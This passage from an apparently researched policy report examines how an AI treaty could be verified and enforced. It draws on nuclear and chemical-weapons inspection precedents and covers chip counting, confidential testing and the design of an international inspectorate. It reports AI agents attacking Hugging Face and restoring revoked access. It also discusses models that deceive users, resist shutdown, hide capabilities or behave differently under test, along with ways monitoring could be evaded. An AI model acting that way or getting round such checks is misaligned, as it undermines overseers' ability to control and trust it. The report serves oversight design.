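Repeating the declared work shows that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could install power meters and other sensors, estimate the site's total computation, and subtract the declared work. If their estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent at a site of 100,000 chips, the developer could hide the output of 5,000 chips, which would be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days. This method is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule about the very largest training runs than the low cap in the draft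 treaty on superintelligence.

Network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips, would provide more detail. Software could then compare this traffic with what the declared work should produce. But inspectors can't read encrypted traffic without the key, and some connections are built so closely into the chips that manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to tap them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic, so a treaty could not yet rely on it.

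Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about making forbidden work impractical. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run a model that answers customers' questions, because text takes up little space. But the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model together. This seems promising for sites permitted only to run existing models, and inspectors would not need to see the developer's code.

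Security features built into the chips could give the most exact account of how they are used. A chip that accepts only approved basic software could sign a certificate for each job, listing the code, data and model it used. But these features have a poor record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of them in 2024. Replacing flawed chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost 120 billion dollars. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust chips designed by an American company, which might contain a hidden way to forge certificates.

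### Checking the test and the tested model

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. An examiner can record the hash of a model's parameters during the test and later compare it with the hash of the model customers use. The examiner should do the same for the instructions and tools that the approval covers. Developers would then have to register every update, even harmless ones, but that burden is tolerable if registration is automatic.

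A dishonest developer could report the correct fingerprint while running another model. If the chip's security features are reliable, the chip could prevent this by calculating and signing the fingerprint itself. Otherwise, inspectors could rerun a random sample of logged questions through the tested model on a trusted cluster and compare the answers with the log. Clearly different answers would suggest that the developer had swapped the model or altered the log.

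The developer doesn't want to hand over its model for the test, and the examiner doesn't want to reveal her questions in case the developer trains the model to pass them. Confidential computing addresses both concerns by running the test in a protected part of the chip. Each side submits its material encrypted, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved and releases only the agreed result. For example, Beijing could learn that an American model misled the user in two of 30,000 conversations without obtaining the model or showing the company the questions. The UK institute AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, but a trial among friendly parties does not show that the protection would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

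Beijing could buy an account with a foreign company and test its product from outside. This would help check compliance with some rules, such as the duty to tell callers they are speaking to an AI system. But the company might give the tester's account a better-behaved model, and outside testing would miss systems the company uses only internally.

### Asking the people involved

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. A government that carefully selects and watches its staff could reduce that chance further.

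Protection and rewards can raise these odds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. For people in authoritarian countries, Scher suggests asylum that extends to their families. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts, keeping to agreed subjects so that the interviews are not used to collect trade secrets.

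Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission by intercepting communications or recruiting informants. But a government may be unwilling to share its evidence with other treaty members, since that could expose an informant. These methods will also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work, because a secret project will need fewer people.

### How ready the methods are

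Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle check all four of the American developer's claims, so one layer might catch what another missed. The build times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the closest equivalents. For network taps, the closest equivalent is a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and can disable the chip if someone interferes.

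| Layer | What it could detect | How ready it is | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | False claims about the code, data, model or test result | Partly on sale, but probably not secure against a state | 1 to 4 years, and more than a year to replace enough chips |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Devices and methods of analysis still needed | 2 to 5 years |
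| Power and other sensors, with re-running of logged work | Hidden use of known chips, and false logs | Some problems unsolved, trusted clusters still needed | 1 to 5 years for tamper-proof cases alone |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready | Little preparation |
| Interviews | Any violation that staff reveal, or on which their accounts conflict | Ready | Little preparation |
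| National intelligence | Hidden sites, and attempts to defeat the other layers | Already in use | None for states with strong agencies |

Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in these time estimates, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic". Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For the next few years, a treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on people, along with chip records and visits to declared sites.

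The layers are also less independent than they seem, because several can fail for the same reason. A government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Hiding a site defeats both sensors and taps, because nobody will have installed them there.

Both teams think verification is achievable with enough effort. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology, since an inspector who can enter a data centre and count chips doesn't need a chip that reports its own location. Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on protecting the inspected party's secrets, and they limit their main proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart's approach is more practical for a treaty in the near future, but governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in some of their most sensitive buildings.

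Neither approach works well for restrictions on research. Scher's later paper cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. He lists 28 possible mechanisms, including AI programs that review a company's code and auditors who work in its offices, but still regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

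His best answer is to check large training runs at monitored sites for undisclosed methods. A secret team might discover a better method on eight chips, but it could not use the method in a large run without revealing it or building a large secret site. These checks would limit the damage from illegal research but would not detect the research itself, which is another reason for a treaty on deception and control to avoid restricting research if it can.

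### Why deception leaves no trace in the power supply

A computing site gives off heat regardless of what its owner says, but a model's tendency to deceive has no comparable physical sign, because the model uses about as much electricity to write a false sentence as a true one. If Chinese inspectors had installed power meters at OpenAI in July, they would have seen chips running an evaluation, which the company could have declared truthfully, but not what the agents were doing to Hugging Face.

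Nobody can yet tell from a model's parameters whether it tends to deceive users or resist control, so inspectors must rely on tests, which the model may recognise as tests. Scher reaches the same conclusion about capabilities, writing that test results "cannot provide definitive evidence" and can only show where to investigate further.

Inspectors can still verify much of the sample clause, because it consists of duties and acts. They can try the shutdown mechanism, check that the company keeps its logs where the system can't alter them, and confirm that it ran the agreed test on the registered model. They could also use the logs to see whether an agent had restored access that staff had revoked. If a system copied itself to other monitored chips without permission, its fingerprint would appear on more chips than anyone had authorised.

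Foreign inspectors could partly verify even the rate of misleading statements to customers. A program inside a protected chip could grade a random sample of real conversations and release only the number of violations. Inspectors would not have to read the messages, but they would have to trust the grading program and confirm that the company had not removed incriminating conversations before sampling.

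Inspectors can't verify a promise that a system will never resist control in some rare situation, or a claim that it isn't hiding what it can do. The developer itself may not know whether these are true, so the American government would know little more than the Chinese government. A deceptive model can also run on a few chips without any inspector knowing it exists. States should therefore promise one another things that inspectors can check, such as tests, records and working shutdown mechanisms, and treat the behaviour of an untested system in an emergency as a risk that verification does not remove.

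### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear arms negotiators have had to decide how much uncertainty about compliance to accept. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would also spy.

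Suppose there were 20 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections, and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Scientists can calculate these odds, but they can't determine whether a 15 per cent risk of exposure is enough to deter a cheat, or whether a 65 per cent chance of missing the test is tolerable. The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections, though they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's text. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

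New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, shows how two rivals can make inspections work. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) groups it with treaties that let states keep a weapon but limit how many they have. The two sides exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, and between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile moving to another base. They had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

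Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side also watched the other by satellite, and the treaty forbade either from interfering with the other's satellites' monitoring.

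The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. After inspections stopped, satellites could still photograph missile silos. A similar dispute would leave members of an AI treaty with less information, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether a model passed its test. Members should therefore agree in advance how each will keep some independent source of information if access ends.

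NIPP (2026), from an American national security think tank, considers the comparison with arms control a mistake. It argues that arms control was designed to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, factories, talent and energy. The objection is strong against treating a model like a missile, since anyone with the file can copy a model, but weaker against counting chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can find and number. It also doesn't rule out inspecting a company's tests and records, which doesn't require counting AI systems.

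### Whether better monitoring creates new doubts

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that checking an AI treaty could become harder as monitoring improves. If the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their data centres to check whether anyone is training a model above an agreed size, the inspectors would also learn how quickly the host country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work. Each government would therefore restrict access. The restrictions would leave doubts about compliance, and the treaty's domestic opponents would use those doubts to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which would revive the fear of spying.

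AI could accelerate this cycle. Better software can find a forbidden training run in a mass of data, but it can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless. For example, monthly reports on chip use might reveal how often a company starts new experiments. Governments must also consider what future systems could learn from data that inspectors store today.

Daley proposes designing monitoring so that it reveals evidence of compliance without exposing other secrets, and so that the inspected state can check what information leaves the site. He calls this "filterability". The covers placed on warheads during New START inspections served a similar purpose. However, Daley doubts that anyone can yet do this for frontier AI against a hostile state.

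The proposals for confidential verification answer part of his argument, because they show that inspections can improve assurance without exposing more secrets. A protected chip that releases only the number of violations gives Beijing better evidence than power bills do, and reveals less about the American company's work. The inspected country also reveals little when it demonstrates a shutdown mechanism or allows staff to report only violations. Even a register of data centres may be acceptable, since Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

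The argument is harder to answer when inspectors need to investigate. Suppose the protected chip reports 40 violations where the treaty allows three. The developer says that the grading program misclassified a joke, and the inspectors want to read the conversations. They can't settle the dispute without reading them, but doing so would expose customers' messages and perhaps how the model works. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could investigate instead and then have its memory wiped, but both governments would first have to trust that system. A hidden flaw in the protected chip would be worse, because it could give a rival the whole model.

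Confidential methods also can't stop intelligence agencies from drawing inferences by combining the treaty's data with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and expects good design only to slow the cycle. He recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists jointly test what each method detects and reveals before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work before states concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. AI changes too quickly for that, so he proposes short rounds of testing that states could begin without a treaty.

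Joint tests would give negotiators better figures, but governments would still have to choose what standard of detection to accept. A treaty should state the smallest undeclared training run or deployment that inspectors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it, and how soon. Speed deserves as much attention as size and probability, because inspectors who find a forbidden model after its developer has copied it may be too late to contain it. If negotiators leave these numbers out, opponents can treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty can't be verified.

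## Enforcement by an international inspectorate

A treaty can state the smallest violation that inspectors must be able to find, but somebody has to employ the inspectors and act on their reports. One solution is an international body whose own staff inspect sites and establish facts, and whose council of member governments rules on whether a state has broken the treaty.

In spring 2023 OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that proposals for international agreements have multiplied since.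 A drafter may learn more from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons than from the nuclear one, because they deal with substances that ordinary industries and hospitals use, and because, of the two, only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

### Counting plutonium

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation should control all atomic power, from the raw materials to the power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and refused. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) contrasts this plan with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help states with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. The IAEA was founded on that basis in 1957. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to let the agency check their nuclear material.

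The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 400. It should then hold 400. If the annual stocktaking finds 398, the other two kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken them, or the scales may be slightly off. Inspectors compare the operator's books with its suppliers' and customers' reports, and measure a random sample of containers. They also seal and film the stores so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit.

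The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of each nuclear material as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice if that much goes missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
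| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, but they are not always cautious. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium already in metal form would take seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month target and still be too late.

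The method works even less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1 per cent, the error in the annual balance is 80 kilograms. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of noticing a loss, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, can detect only losses of at least about 2.9 times that error, or 234 kilograms, which is enough for 29 bombs. At such plants they therefore depend heavily on cameras and more frequent stocktaking.

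### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the declared fuel. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used that power at a place a state had not declared. It learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access and other governments supplied intelligence.

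In 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to the basic inspection agreement. States that accept it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states had the protocol in force by 2025. Brazil and Egypt were among those that did not.

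When inspectors report a breach, the case goes to the 35-state Board of Governors, which can find by simple majority that a state has failed to comply. The Board can suspend technical help, but for anything stronger it must report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto either measure.

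North Korea shows how slowly enforcement can work. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council that April, but the Council only asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and later froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States. After that deal collapsed, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the next month. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned for a time but have had no access since April 2009.

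The inspectorate was weakest against determined governments, as in Iraq and North Korea. In Iraq, it didn't know where to look. In North Korea, it used good science to detect the false declaration early, but the governments that received its report could not agree on what to do.

### Chemical weapons and the unused inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. To ban weapons without banning the chemical industry, the convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition allows a waterworks to store chlorine for treating water but prohibits putting the same chlorine in a bomb.

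Because inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for, the convention adds lists of chemicals and thresholds. For example, a company that makes more than one tonne a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, must report it through its government. Above ten tonnes, it must also accept inspections. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible plants. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, though the OPCW visits riskier plants more often.

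The lists can be out of date. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on any of them. It was already illegal as a weapon because the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Member states agreed to add it in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The convention also provides for challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The host can cover equipment and restrict access to sensitive rooms, but it must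 try to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused might retaliate with a request of its own. The accused also gets at least 12 hours' notice and can then keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours. If it uses those five days to remove the evidence, the inspection may make it look innocent. Governments have preferred milder steps. In October 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, but none asked for an inspection. Access may also be less certain than the treaty suggests, since a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

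Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had removed them by June 2014. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The next year OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. The OPCW's penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

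Even so, the OPCW has verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that the convention's members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Inspection works well when a government wants to prove that it is complying, and the governments of frontier AI developers' home countries might sometimes want that too.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

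The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, also bans weapons based on their purpose, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council.

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents. Around the time the treaty took effect, it was expanding a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Defectors later described the programme, and Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

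Governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995 that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a vaccine plant can use the same equipment as a weapons plant and a cheat can destroy evidence quickly. Supporters replied that inspectors would at least make cheating harder and give governments a way to pursue suspicions. Some developing countries also wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western states resisted. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

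The convention still has no inspectors. A unit of about four people supports it, and only a little over half of its members file the yearly reports they have promised. A working group has been discussing verification again since 2023.

Inspecting AI would raise many of the same problems as inspecting for violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. A small site may be enough for prohibited work, the same equipment has good and bad uses, and companies fear losing their secrets. In 2001, the United States argued that weak inspections under the convention would be worse than none because they would create false confidence. That is hard to believe after the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk, which happened when the convention had no inspections.

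### Designs for an AI agency

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of a technology in return for limits on its most dangerous uses. It would enforce few prohibitions, mainly against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and against AI systems that pose a real risk of being impossible to control or contain. States would also have to ensure that every deployed system is traceable to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would share information about systems that do not meet this requirement and receive reports of emergencies. The worst cases could go to the Security Council.

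The traceability rule would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could see an intrusion but not whose agents were behind it. The design is less detailed on uncontrollable AI. Chesterman saw no immediate danger in 2021 and thought states might realistically agree on a principle of control, with periodic reviews of whether research needed limits. An inspector could do little to enforce such a principle. His main red lines also don't include deceiving a bank's customer.

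The agency in his later proposal would have less power over companies. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an agency that would maintain shared evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build their own regulators. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without a universal treaty, and the United States and China could join later. This agency would be far easier to set up, but the coalition could not send inspectors to OpenAI or DeepSeek and would have to influence them by other means.

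Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had earlier called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders.

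In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on the company rather than the model. They argue that constraints on the development and deployment process can be verified, reported and independently audited. This approach suits the duties in the sample clause quite well.

The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes reserving inspections for the most capable systems and basing them on monitoring computing power. National law, shared thresholds for testing and compulsory incident reports would cover the rest. That division seems right, because an inspectorate that had to check every bank's chatbot would have little time for frontier developers.

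### Seats and votes

Chesterman attributes part of the IAEA's effectiveness to its Board. The Board meets five times a year and oversees the agency directly, while the conference of all members meets once a year. In practice, 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to states chosen for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. An AI council could similarly reserve seats for states that host frontier developers or make essential chips, and let the other members elect representatives of countries that mostly use the systems.

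An inspectorate would need access to Taiwan, which packages most leading AI chips, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member. Taiwan does not belong to the IAEA either, yet the agency's inspectors have checked its nuclear material for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

Voting rules are harder to design. If findings of breach required consensus, as decisions do in the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States could block any finding against OpenAI, and China could block any against DeepSeek. Under a simple majority, a bloc of states could condemn a rival's company for political reasons.

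Different decisions could follow different voting rules. A requested inspection could go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could publish their findings, with secrets removed, before the council votes. The great powers could keep a veto over penalties and treaty changes. They might still refuse to join, and a veto over penalties would be a serious weakness. But a government that used its veto to protect one of its companies would have to do so after the facts were public.

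*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring and disputes. It would also permit very high-risk AI only inside a joint international laboratory. Keeping disputes separate from politics would help a state that is falsely accused. The laboratory would need particularly independent inspectors, because member governments would otherwise be judging their own project.

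### Staff and secrets

The IAEA checks more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations with a few hundred inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer companies to visit but more trouble hiring. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic advertised for a specialist with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and how OpenAI reportedly sought someone similar. Such specialists used to work for defence ministries or international bodies. If developers can attract the kind of chemist the OPCW employs, they can presumably also attract the AI researchers an inspectorate would need.

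National institutes such as AISI could lend examiners, but China is very unlikely to accept a team made up of British and American officials, so the teams should include several nationalities. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years' service, which brings in people with fresh knowledge but also removes experienced inspectors. AI inspectors who leave will often get their best offers from companies they have inspected, so the treaty should require a waiting period before they can join one and pay them during it.

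The head of the agency needs protection too. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled his dismissal unlawful, but too late to keep him in the post.

Companies have resisted inspections mainly to protect their secrets. According to Chesterman, states opposed an IAEA database of nuclear materials partly to protect commercial information. American law also forbids OPCW inspectors to send samples from the United States to foreign laboratories. A similar rule for AI would keep a model's parameters inside the developer's building, and inspectors could still test the model using the confidential methods already described. The inspectorate would also need to punish staff who leak secrets and compensate companies for the losses. Without these protections, frontier developers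 would probably fight the treaty as hard as biotechnology firms fought the protocol in 2001.

The OPCW can't take on the work with its current powers. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects chemical weapons, but Sofi points out that it can't make companies submit their evaluations for review. That would require a new treaty or an amendment that few states would welcome.

### Speed

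The IAEA's shortest detection target is one month. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days.

If a treaty with the chemical convention's timetable had been in force in July 2026, another government would not have known whom to accuse until OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. OpenAI would then have had 12 hours' notice of an inspection and could have kept inspectors outside for a further 108 hours. They might have entered on 26 July, the day after OpenAI stopped all use of the research model. Inspectors could still have learned a great deal from the logs, as METR did, but only if nobody had altered them.

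An AI inspectorate should be able to order a company to preserve its records within minutes of a request, before inspectors travel to the site. It could also keep staff permanently at the largest developers, as the IAEA does at some large nuclear plants. The company and its national regulator would still be responsible for stopping an escaped agent, since an official abroad who needs a council's permission will be too slow.

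Rules also take time to change. According to The Indian Express, a UN expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and produced its 11 voluntary norms only in 2015. The Novichok case suggests a better arrangement, in which a broad prohibition in the treaty covers new threats at once and technical lists follow when members agree on them. For AI, the treaty itself could ban restoring revoked access, while an annex could contain the test questions, grading rules and thresholds, which the inspectorate's scientists would update under a faster procedure.

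### Can inspectors count AI?

A Foreign Affairs essay makes the usual case against comparing AI to nuclear weapons, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*. Governments can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most AI under commercial pressure. The essay adds that people who draw the comparison overrate nuclear controls. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that governments kept nuclear technology out of public hands from the start, while AI is already part of daily life.

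Material accounting can detect the theft of plutonium because the plant's stock falls by the amount taken. A thief who copies a model leaves the original with the developer, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model's behaviour is even harder to verify, because the model may act differently when it recognises an inspector's test.

The best reply is that inspectors can count chips even if they can't count models, and the small number of suppliers helps. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a group that studied a pause on training write that ASML's most advanced machines travel in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that a single German firm, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. They estimate that going well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to explain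 what all those chips were doing. They propose ending production of chips that can train new models and making only chips designed to run approved ones.

An inspectorate could define a significant quantity for chips as the number of hidden chips that could complete a forbidden training run by the time inspectors notice. If the run needs C FLOP, each chip performs r FLOP per second and inspectors need t seconds to notice, that number is C/(r × t). On the slower assumption used for the 16-chip limit, an H100 performs about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

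| Time inspectors need to notice | H100s needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP | H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| Three months | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| One year | 640 | 6,400 |

Inspectors who notice a violation within a month can therefore overlook about 12 times as many chips as inspectors who need a year. Satellites can find sites not much larger than 7,800 chips, but a site of 640 is well below that size, so only a quick inspectorate has a reasonable chance of success. These numbers shrink as training becomes more efficient, whereas the eight kilograms of plutonium needed for a bomb will be the same in 2030 as in 1970. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then three years from now 290 chips will do in a month what 7,800 do today.

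Counting chips would also not show whether a permitted model deceives its users. It can warn governments of a large training run, and Daley considers an agreement to provide such warning more modest than a cap but still useful. He thinks the United States and China might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last. For deception and resistance to control, the chemical convention is the better precedent, because its inspectors compare what a plant does with the purpose its owner declares. An AI inspectorate would probably need both engineers to count chips at data centres and examiners to check tests, logs and shutdown mechanisms at companies.

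### The politics in late 2026

An agency with those powers has supporters, but few of them host a frontier developer. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call on frontier AI that more than 30 countries now back. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the leaders wanted mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, and Regroup Playbook reports that they asked countries to explore whether a new institution is needed. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes the call more strongly, as a proposal for an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

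IPS Journal argues that governments can act quickly in a crisis, citing the International Energy Agency, which they created soon after the oil shock of the early 1970s, but that agency's core members shared an interest in obtaining oil. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, but that is different from letting foreign inspectors into companies such as DeepSeek.

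Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope that the two countries will now agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Trager (2026) instead proposes an international standards body modelled on those in finance. It would need no inspectors of its own if national regulators enforced its standards.

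## Enforcement by national regulators and market access

Trager's standards body would judge governments and leave companies to national regulators. A country that regulated its developers badly would lose access to other members' markets and technology. Aviation and banking have worked roughly this way for decades, and in both industries the threat of exclusion has changed how governments behave. But the threat works best on countries that would lose more from exclusion than the other members would, which does not describe the United States or China.

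### How aviation audits governments

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for civil aviation. Regroup Playbook recounts that the Americans wanted "freedom in the air", while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never settled this and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. They agreed on technical matters such as weather reports and pilots' licences, and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose standards now fill 19 annexes. ICAO has no power over airlines. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator licenses pilots, aircraft and airlines. Other governments must accept those licences if the standards behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

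For decades, nobody systematically checked whether national regulators were enforcing the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators, and in 1999 ICAO made its own audits compulsory.

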